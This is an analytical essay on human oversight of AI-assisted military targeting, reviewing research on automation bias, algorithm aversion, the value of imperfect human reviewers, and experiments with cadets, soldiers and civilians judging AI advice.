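General research on AI oversight identifies most of what a person needs in order to exercise judgment. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), people oversee a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over it, "epistemic access" (knowledge of the situation), self-control and intentions that fit the role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that self-control includes keeping their attention on the task. Weapons policies largely assume good intentions. If that assumption is right, the other three requirements can be turned into four practical conditions for an operator or commander.

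The person must be able to predict how the weapon will behave in the place where it will be used, including the circumstances in which it tends to fail, but does not need to know how the software works. Horowitz and Scharre similarly ask that operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully.

The person must also have calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more in situations where it is accurate and less in situations where it is not. Knowing the system's average error rate does not ensure this, because a person who knows it can still accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one. Experiments have found that people make both mistakes.

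A person needs enough time and attention to make the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three steps that researchers can check separately: the relevant information must be available, the person must notice it, and the person must interpret it correctly. Time pressure and fatigue can keep a person from noticing the information or interpreting it correctly, even when the screen shows all of it.

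Finally, the person must be able to refuse or stop the attack in practice. Besides a working button, this requires what Gaube and colleagues describe as authority, skill and willingness to act. They also consider how much effort or money intervening would take and whether it would harm the person's reputation. An analyst whose superiors treat every rejection as obstruction is much less able to refuse, even if the software offers that option. Losing the choice may also affect how people see their role. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than overseers who had one. The experiment does not show that they performed worse.

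These conditions help to establish whether a person who has a legal duty is able to perform it. Lawyers may object that the conditions are not new, which would be a fair complaint if they were meant as new legal duties. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* makes that complaint about a proposed requirement that combatants gather relevant information before an attack, which the law of war already demands.

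### Does a rule protect anyone when the conditions fail?

The case against relying on a human-control rule can be set out in five steps:

1. The rule protects people only if it prevents some wrongful attacks.
2. It prevents them only if the person in control acts differently when the machine is wrong from when it is right.
3. Someone who lacks any of the four conditions cannot do this.
4. In some uses of these weapons, people do lack at least one of them.
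5. In those uses, the rule protects no one.

The first premise leaves out some of the reasons people want human control, but a reviewer who approves by reflex does little to serve those either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give human control three functions: to prevent violations of the law, to make accountability possible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Holding a reflexive reviewer accountable would be unfair, and it is hard to see what moral agency has gone into the decision.

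The second premise has an exception. If every attack needs approval, the number of approvals people can complete in a day limits the number of attacks. Even thoughtless approval can therefore spare some people by slowing the force down. This protection disappears if the force hires more reviewers or gives each of them less time.

The third premise is the weakest. The conditions can be partly met, and someone who partly understands a weapon may still catch its most obvious errors. The premise holds when a condition fails completely, as when the operator has no information or no means of stopping the weapon. In most other cases, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the rule protects fewer people than it appears to. Experiments and the operational record are needed to establish how often the conditions fail, and how badly.

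An ineffective rule may also do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. This makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the people overseeing it. The agency's case would then need public review and approval.

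How well Green's criticism applies to weapons depends on what an armed force would do without the rule. If it would field the weapon anyway, the excuse the rule provides has made nothing worse. If doubtful officials or legislators agreed only because an operator would be watching, the criticism applies in full. Public review would be harder for a secret weapon than for a welfare algorithm, but a defence ministry could still be required to show that its operators catch errors before it counts the operators as a safeguard.

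Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped, and early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed much of the control back to pilots who were more used to monitoring the automation than flying the plane themselves. The aircraft crashed within five minutes, killing 228 people, and American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

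The closest parallel to supervising a weapon is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The safety driver was looking down. A year later, Uber was clear of criminal liability but the driver could still be charged with manslaughter, MIT Technology Review reported.

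Elish's cases show that this can happen, though not how often. They concern perceptions of blame, mainly in the American media, not legal liability. Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. A military inquiry might be equally careful. But if it blames an operator who had no way of recognising the error, the manufacturer and the military have less reason to correct the design.

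Defenders of human review can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Green's own evidence includes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. If 10 of every 100 targets a system nominates are wrong and reviewers catch three of those 10, they prevent three wrongful attacks.

That reply is good as long as review doesn't change which systems a force is willing to use. Suppose the force adopts software that gets 20 in every 100 wrong because it is reassured by the reviewers. If they still catch three in ten errors, 14 wrongful attacks go ahead, more than the better software would have caused with no review. The value of imperfect review therefore depends on how many errors it catches and how many extra errors people tolerate because of it.

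Another reply is that unaided people also make terrible mistakes. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the British Parliament, notes that supporters of autonomous weapons generally expect them to produce ethically better outcomes than people would. Green likewise accepts that algorithms can outperform officials. This is a reason to compare the person and machine together with each of them alone, rather than with perfect judgment. But it supports using the machine more than it supports requiring a person to supervise it. If the machine is more accurate and the supervisor cannot recognise its mistakes, the supervisor adds nothing to its accuracy. Error rates also will not persuade opponents who believe that only people can make moral decisions.

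### Three cases

An analyst who has ten seconds to approve an attack on a house that software has nominated cannot compare the nomination with other intelligence or find out who is inside. The condition of time and attention therefore fails, even if the analyst understands the software well and is free to refuse. Calibrated trust probably fails too, since the analyst cannot look for signs that this nomination is worse than usual. The time needed varies with the situation. An analyst who has already studied the house for an hour may need only ten seconds to confirm that nothing has changed, and a naval officer may need even less to recognise a missile approaching over an empty sea.

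A supervisor may have an abort button and plenty of time, but a screen that shows only the weapon's own conclusion, such as "hostile missile". That supervisor cannot tell correct identifications from mistaken ones. Aborting one engagement in ten at random would stop a tenth of the mistaken attacks and a tenth of the justified ones. If the weapon is usually right, the sensible policy is never to abort, which makes the button useless against misidentification. The button would still help with faults the supervisor can see without knowing what the target is, such as a gun firing outside its permitted sector. A separate camera, a radio call or a list of friendly flights would help the supervisor more than a better button would.

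In the last case, a commander approved a radar-hunting munition hours before it attacked, for a small area and a short period. This commander was not present at the attack and could no longer stop it, yet may have met the conditions better than the other two. The commander had time to study the area and the weapon's weaknesses, and could have refused to launch. Scholars disagree about whether that is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one camp that requires a human decision close in time to each attack, and another that thinks proper planning under NATO's procedures can be enough. They agree with the second camp that control need not be immediate, but doubt that existing procedures will ensure control.

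Under Davidovic's minimum, if the munition destroys a radar in a stretch of desert that the commander had good reason to think would stay empty, the commander's judgment largely explains the result. If the radar has since moved next to a hospital, and the limits did not account for that change, the commander's judgment explains why the munition was launched but not why it was right to attack that radar.

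## Why people rely too much or too little on automated advice

Psychologists have studied calibrated trust more directly in the laboratory than the other three conditions for judgment. They have found that people fail at it through automation bias, which is relying on a system too much, and through algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is better than the alternative.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a house that software has wrongly identified as a target. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an air-defence operator who depends on the console to mark friendly aircraft may not recognise one that it fails to mark.

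Complacency means checking a system less than one should because it usually works. Some researchers treat it as a separate phenomenon from automation bias. Others, including Parasuraman and Manzey in their 2010 synthesis, think the same processes of attention and decision-making produce both (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*). The dispute matters in practice because a better display might help an operator who never looked at the contradicting evidence, but probably would not help one who looked and believed the machine anyway.

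### The founding experiment

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong, whereas the gauges and map were always right.

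In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, an automated aid gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The wrong instructions were seeded errors, which researchers insert deliberately to see whether people catch them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the gauges or map in front of them contradicted each one.

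Even so, the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided students. But the aid alone was right 88 times, so the students using it added almost nothing. They made up for five or six of its 12 failures but mishandled about five of the 88 events it got right.

Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students earning course credit, who have little reason to be careful. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire, and in a questionnaire afterwards the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose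 one. They knew the right rule but did not follow it, which is a problem for policies that rely on teaching operators what a system can and cannot do.

### Why people stop checking

Skitka's group offered several explanations. People prefer to use the least mental effort. They also work less hard when they share a task, and sharing one with an automated aid may have much the same effect as sharing it with a colleague. They may also defer to the computer as an authority. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. That is only a correlation, but a much larger recent experiment also suggests that effort matters. Its 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting took extra work, as did those with a favourable attitude to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*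 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

How much people rely on automated advice also depends on how hard it is to check. Human-factors researchers used to think that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers, kept 40, and found the bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnostic ones in which the machine's answer was hard to verify. An analyst with one nominated target and no distractions is therefore still at risk of automation bias if checking the target means comparing telephone records, imagery and informants' reports.

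The evidence is less clear-cut than the theory. Few of the 40 studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, neither task complexity nor interruptions changed the number of automation-bias errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" is misleading because it suggests a single fault in the user, when several mechanisms can produce the same error. Training, the usual response, does not address all of these mechanisms.

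### Accurate systems and rare failures

People make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Lyell and Coiera reported this as a consistent finding, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Users of a system that almost never performs badly have less reason to keep checking it and get very little practice at recognising a failure.

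People learn slowly from experience how much to rely on automated advice. Suppose an analyst has checked 300 target nominations from the software in a row and found every one correct. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with software that gets one nomination in a hundred wrong. Even this conclusion holds only if the checks would have revealed errors. After an attack, an assessment may show that the building is destroyed without showing whether it was the right building. If the analyst rejects a target, nobody attacks it, and the analyst may never find out whether the rejection was a mistake.

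People can overreact to the first failure they notice. Romeo and Conti report that failures, particularly the first, can significantly erode trust. An operator might go from hardly checking a system to hardly using it, without learning which situations cause it to fail.

People also can't rely on their own sense of certainty. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of clinicians working on difficult eye cases, in which conversational AI made them more confident even when it led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

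General distrust of an automated aid does not stop people from following its wrong instructions. The students in Skitka's experiment thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

### Rejecting advice that is right

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive errors by AI less readily than errors by other people, while a well-known 2019 paper found that people preferred advice from AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, tries to reconcile such results. It proposes that people's preferences depend on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and the task calls for personal treatment. If so, an operator might welcome a computer's estimate of a missile's path but resist its estimate of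 how many people live in a house.

People also seem to judge automated advice differently when they have to act on it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but regard AI advice as equally valid when they are bystanders. The finding concerns consumers choosing things like health plans, so it may not apply to officers, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys that only ask soldiers what they think of AI.

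People also rely too little on automated advice when they overestimate their own skill, according to the research survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). In some tasks, even skilled operators do worse by intervening. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual therefore instructs pilots to monitor the launch closely but to "attempt to remain out of the loop".

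Someone who rejects all machine output would get a perfect score on a test that counts only the errors a person catches. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests must also measure whether people accept correct output.

### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones. The table compares the results for two such reviewers with the results when there is no review.

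| | No review | Reviewer catches 20% of errors | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets approved | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Correct targets approved | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Correct targets rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In general, let *p* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

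$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Review lowers this share only if the reviewer rejects wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones (*c* > *f*). The better reviewer in the table rejects 125 nominations. If someone rejected 125 at random instead, 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. So if Israel published how often its analysts reject Habsora's nominations, that figure alone would not show whether they were catching mistakes.

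Whether review is worth having also depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *H* be the harm done by attacking one wrong target and *L* the loss from rejecting one correct target. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it does more good than harm if

$$p\,c\,H > (1-p)\,f\,L$$

With the numbers above, the better reviewer is worthwhile if attacking a wrong target is more than about 0.56 times as bad as missing a correct one, and the weaker reviewer only if attacking a wrong target is more than 2.25 times as bad. If the wrong target is a family's home and the correct one is a minor weapons store, the ratio is well above 2.25, so even the weaker reviewer is worthwhile. For a warship under missile attack, *L* could be the loss of the ship and its crew while *p* is very small, and an operator who sometimes halts the gun by mistake could do more harm than good.

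Better software can let more wrong targets through if it leads the reviewer to check less. Suppose an upgrade cuts the share of wrong nominations from 10% to 5%. If the reviewer still catches 80% of them, 10 wrong targets get through per 1,000 nominations instead of 20. But if the reviewer responds to the software's good record by checking less, and the catch rate falls to 40%, 30 get through. In this example, the upgrade makes things worse if the catch rate falls below 60%. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives a reason to expect some drop, but not one that large.

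A competent reviewer can also look obstructive when errors are rare. If 1% of nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly rejects 5% of the valid targets will reject about 58 targets in every 1,000, only eight of them correctly. A commander who learns or suspects that six out of seven objections are mistaken will be tempted to discourage objections.

### Remedies and their side effects

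Training people about automation bias makes them less likely to follow wrong automated instructions, but no better at noticing events the automation misses. In a later experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared three versions of the training. Students who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after the standard training. They missed as many unannounced events as the other students. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen.

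*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of physicians who had received training in AI. All of them could consult a chatbot's suggestions on six diagnostic cases, but half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for accuracy, against 84.9% for the others, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Training therefore did not make the physicians immune to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much training helped. Kahn and colleagues found less automation bias among West Point cadets than in the general public, but cadets differ from the public in other ways besides training.

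Showing people where a system fails can make them rely on it less in general without making them better at choosing when to rely on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes this result from an exercise designed to expose a model's weaknesses. In the formula, such training may raise *f* along with *c*. Warnings may at least prompt people to look at more evidence. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring software, participants who knew that the system had made errors clicked on detailed data 22 times on average, compared with 12 times in the control group. Participants reminded of their responsibility clicked 14.5 times. The groups were small and varied widely, and clicking on data does not mean that a person will catch an error.

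Displaying the system's confidence should help people decide which cases to check, and it significantly improved calibration in *Engaging with AI* (2025). But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser, found no benefit in accuracy, speed or workload from displayed confidence. Earlier studies that found a benefit had given participants a second task, so confidence figures may be most useful to people who are too busy to check everything. The figure can also mislead, since the software may report high confidence that a well-disguised decoy is a real target.

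A system can also use confidence figures to send doubtful cases to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions that the model got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 that it got wrong, which are the kind of cases where a military force would most need human review. When people saw a wrong answer from the model, they adopted it more than half the time.

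Explanations of AI advice help users less than their popularity suggests. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations whether or not they were right. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often do not improve accuracy on their own, and that very technical or very simple ones may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). An explanation that a telephone places a suspect at an address is of little use to an analyst who cannot quickly see when someone last confirmed the location.

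Explaining why the machine could be wrong may also help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested giving users supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. Using both in one session reduced inappropriate reliance and improved decisions, because one addressed too little reliance and the other too much. However, the method needs a running measure of each user's trust, which would be hard to collect from analysts at work.

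Making people record their own judgment before they see the machine's has better support. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt automatic acceptance. A 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, and *AI Watchdog* reports that it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed with 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard. That task closely resembles judging whether a suspect is a combatant. *Engaging with AI* adds that extra questions can lead people to overthink and rely on the system too little. The technique also requires a person to make a decision before the machine acts, and the operator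 of a battery in auto-fire mode has no such decision to make.

The evidence on adding a second reviewer conflicts. Pairs in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment did no better than individuals on either kind of error, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the methods with positive effects. The results may differ because the pairs watched the same display and shared responsibility for it, and the second member was also busy with multiplication problems.

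Even a fully independent second reviewer increases the number of correct targets rejected. Suppose two reviewers each catch 20% of wrong targets and reject 5% of correct ones, and either can veto an attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 36% of the wrong targets, so 64 get through in the original example instead of 80, but they also reject about 88 correct targets instead of 45. If both rely on the same faulty intelligence, their mistakes will largely coincide and the gain will be smaller, so a force that adds a second reviewer should give that person separate evidence and withhold the first reviewer's decision.

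## Experiments on target decisions with cadets, soldiers and civilians

Most studies of automated advice have involved pilots, doctors and students. Recently, several teams have asked people to make decisions about military targets, and some recruited cadets or serving soldiers. The results look contradictory. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice, Israeli soldiers were warier of software than of human analysts, Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore software labels, and American civilians reversed most of their decisions when a robot randomly disagreed with them.

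### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

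Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with people's knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about as much as they should.

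The claim about experts is doubtful. The rate of changed answers counts both mistakes and corrections. People with the most AI background changed their answers even less often than the novices, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to AI, so by the same measure the experts could be the most averse. Few participants had that much AI background. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest was 0.86.

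Participants also had good reason to take advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had little to lose by deferring to an adviser who might know better.

People also deferred to human advisers, and changed their answers most often for an analyst with extensive training. They preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in training. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by only 1.7 percentage points, so the public paid little attention to the kind of assurance that weapons policies rely on.

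### Cadets and civilians compared

The West Point study raises doubts about Horowitz and Kahn's view that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. They had seen no reason for the two groups to differ at the task. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same ten-aircraft test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

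The error counts include only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. The table shows the main results and the share of practice rounds each group got right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
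| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong in about half the rounds. The error rates in those rounds are therefore about twice as high. Kahn and colleagues estimate them at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. The cadets still did much better, although their result is based on 20 errors.

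Even 8.3% understates how often cadets would fail to correct a wrong identification by the AI. The researchers count an error as automation bias only if the cadet started with the right answer and gave it up. They don't count cases where the cadet independently made the same mistake as the AI, although the aircraft is still misidentified. If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, then in every 100 rounds with wrong advice, they would have started with the wrong answer in about 23 and switched to it in another eight. They would therefore have caught about 69 of the AI's 100 errors, rather than the 92 implied by the 8.3% rate alone. The same calculation gives about 34 for civilians.

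A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion appear to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including those who were already right. Kahn and colleagues describe these figures as the rate at which participants rejected correct advice, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to good advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have included correct advice. If the cadets' 229 counted cases were all rejections, they would have rejected 89% of that advice, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right.

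These counts can be roughly corrected by assuming that participants were as accurate as they had been in practice. In about 200 of the 229 cases, the cadet would then have already agreed with the AI. That leaves about 30 real rejections, against 29 cases in which a cadet changed a wrong answer to the right one. For civilians, the same method gives about 300 rejections and 80 corrections. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, cadets would therefore have rejected its advice about half the time, and civilians about four-fifths of the time. The time limit and partly hidden features probably made these rounds harder than practice, so the estimates could be well off. Even so, the nearly identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are not good evidence that the two groups were equally averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence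 in one's first answer.

### Did training make the difference?

The study of West Point cadets did not test the effect of training, because every cadet had been through the academy's programme and the researchers did not assign anyone to receive more or less of it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a success for training.

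Cadets knew more about AI, scoring on average nearly twice as high as civilians on the knowledge questions, and were more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people. But in Kahn and colleagues' analysis, only belonging to the West Point sample significantly predicted whether participants followed wrong advice. Background in AI, beliefs about it and accuracy during practice did not. Something else about the cadets may therefore explain their advantage, such as how West Point selects them or how seriously they take a task that resembles their future work.

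The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from that gap. Men also made up 72% of the cadets but 43% of the civilians. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

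Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, whereas the civilians in this comparison changed theirs at almost the same rate for both. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded confidence among the cadets. Favoring the tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment that adviser was right no more often than the other. An officer who relies on a test certificate needs to know whether the tests covered the place where the system is now used.

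Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A direct test would randomly assign half of a group of soldiers to the training, then compare how the two halves handle right and wrong advice.

The study also covers only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the researchers could not see whether people miss things that the software does not flag. An analyst who rejects every false statement in a target file may still approve an attack on a school because the school is not in the file.

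### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross ran the experiments closest to real targeting and published them in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assess intelligence that either AI or human analysts have produced about a target, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

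In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that lawyers and ethicists often assume, without evidence from targeting decisions, that people will defer to targeting software. The criticism is fair, and this study is the largest attempt so far to supply that evidence.

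Approval rates do not show whether people recognise wrong targets. Soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from AI, but if the extra strikes they rejected were all on valid targets, their caution protected nobody. To test this, researchers would have to include targets they knew to be wrong and count how many of them the participants rejected. The published descriptions report only differences in approval.

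The same gap makes "aversion" a questionable label. If the software is less accurate than the analysts, or soldiers have good reason to think so, approving fewer of its targets is reasonable. Soldiers could also trust software less than an analyst and still trust it too much. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to software more than to people, but it does not show that they rely on software to the right degree.

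More detailed information about the target eliminated the difference between the two sources. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, describes this as the effect of "explainable AI" and adds that it "promotes more thoughtful evaluations". That may be true, but in other fields explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The higher approval rate is an improvement if the details help soldiers recognise sound intelligence, but if they only make the software look thorough, soldiers will approve more wrong targets too. Repeating the experiment with some false target files would distinguish between these possibilities.

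Press reports of hasty approvals in Gaza do not necessarily contradict these findings, because survey participants have no queue of targets and no superior waiting for an answer. Even wary reviewers can approve many attacks if they receive many nominations. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. A reviewer who rejected half of the AI system's targets would still approve 175 in a week, more than the human-led process found in a year.

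### What soldiers say about AI

Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment on trust in AI in the US military and an earlier study, with Robert Sparrow, of cadets' attitudes. They summarise this work as finding that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, in which people evaluate hypothetical options whose features the researchers vary. This method can show what kind of system officers would trust, but it does not test whether they would catch a wrong recommendation.

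In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following its advice blindly. But people's reports of their reliance can differ from their behavior, as they did for the airline pilots who acted on a false fire message.

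### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of a 2024 experiment on decisions to shoot, with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared and eventually produced a weapon or a harmless object. The trainees fired by clicking a mouse, and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

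Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software adds to video, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong. In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 other trainees. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

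This is reasonable evidence that labels matter little when people can see well. The evidence for blurred footage is much weaker because the sample was small. For one set of blurred clips, the researchers' statistical model gives an 87% chance of a correct decision with wrong labels and a 70% chance with no labels. A 17-point difference would matter a great deal on a battlefield, but its direction is odd, since wrong labels should not help. With 27 participants, differences of that size can arise by chance, and a real effect of the labels could easily go undetected.

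A more worrying result, which has little to do with the labels, is that trainees often shot a stranger who was carrying a camera. In one set of clear clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. For a stranger in military clothing, with wrong labels, the model estimates that trainees decided correctly 94% of the time if the object was a rifle. If it was a camera, they correctly held fire only 32% of the time and so shot the person carrying it about two times in three.

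Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that trainees decided correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. Those percentages conflict with the camera results, but would fit them much better if they meant that 96% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were correct and 69% of their decisions to shoot were.

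A correct label on the camera might have prevented some of these mistakes, as supporters of such software hope. The published model cannot show whether it did, because it estimates a single effect of labels across both objects. If labels helped with the camera but made no difference with the rifle, the benefit could disappear in the average.

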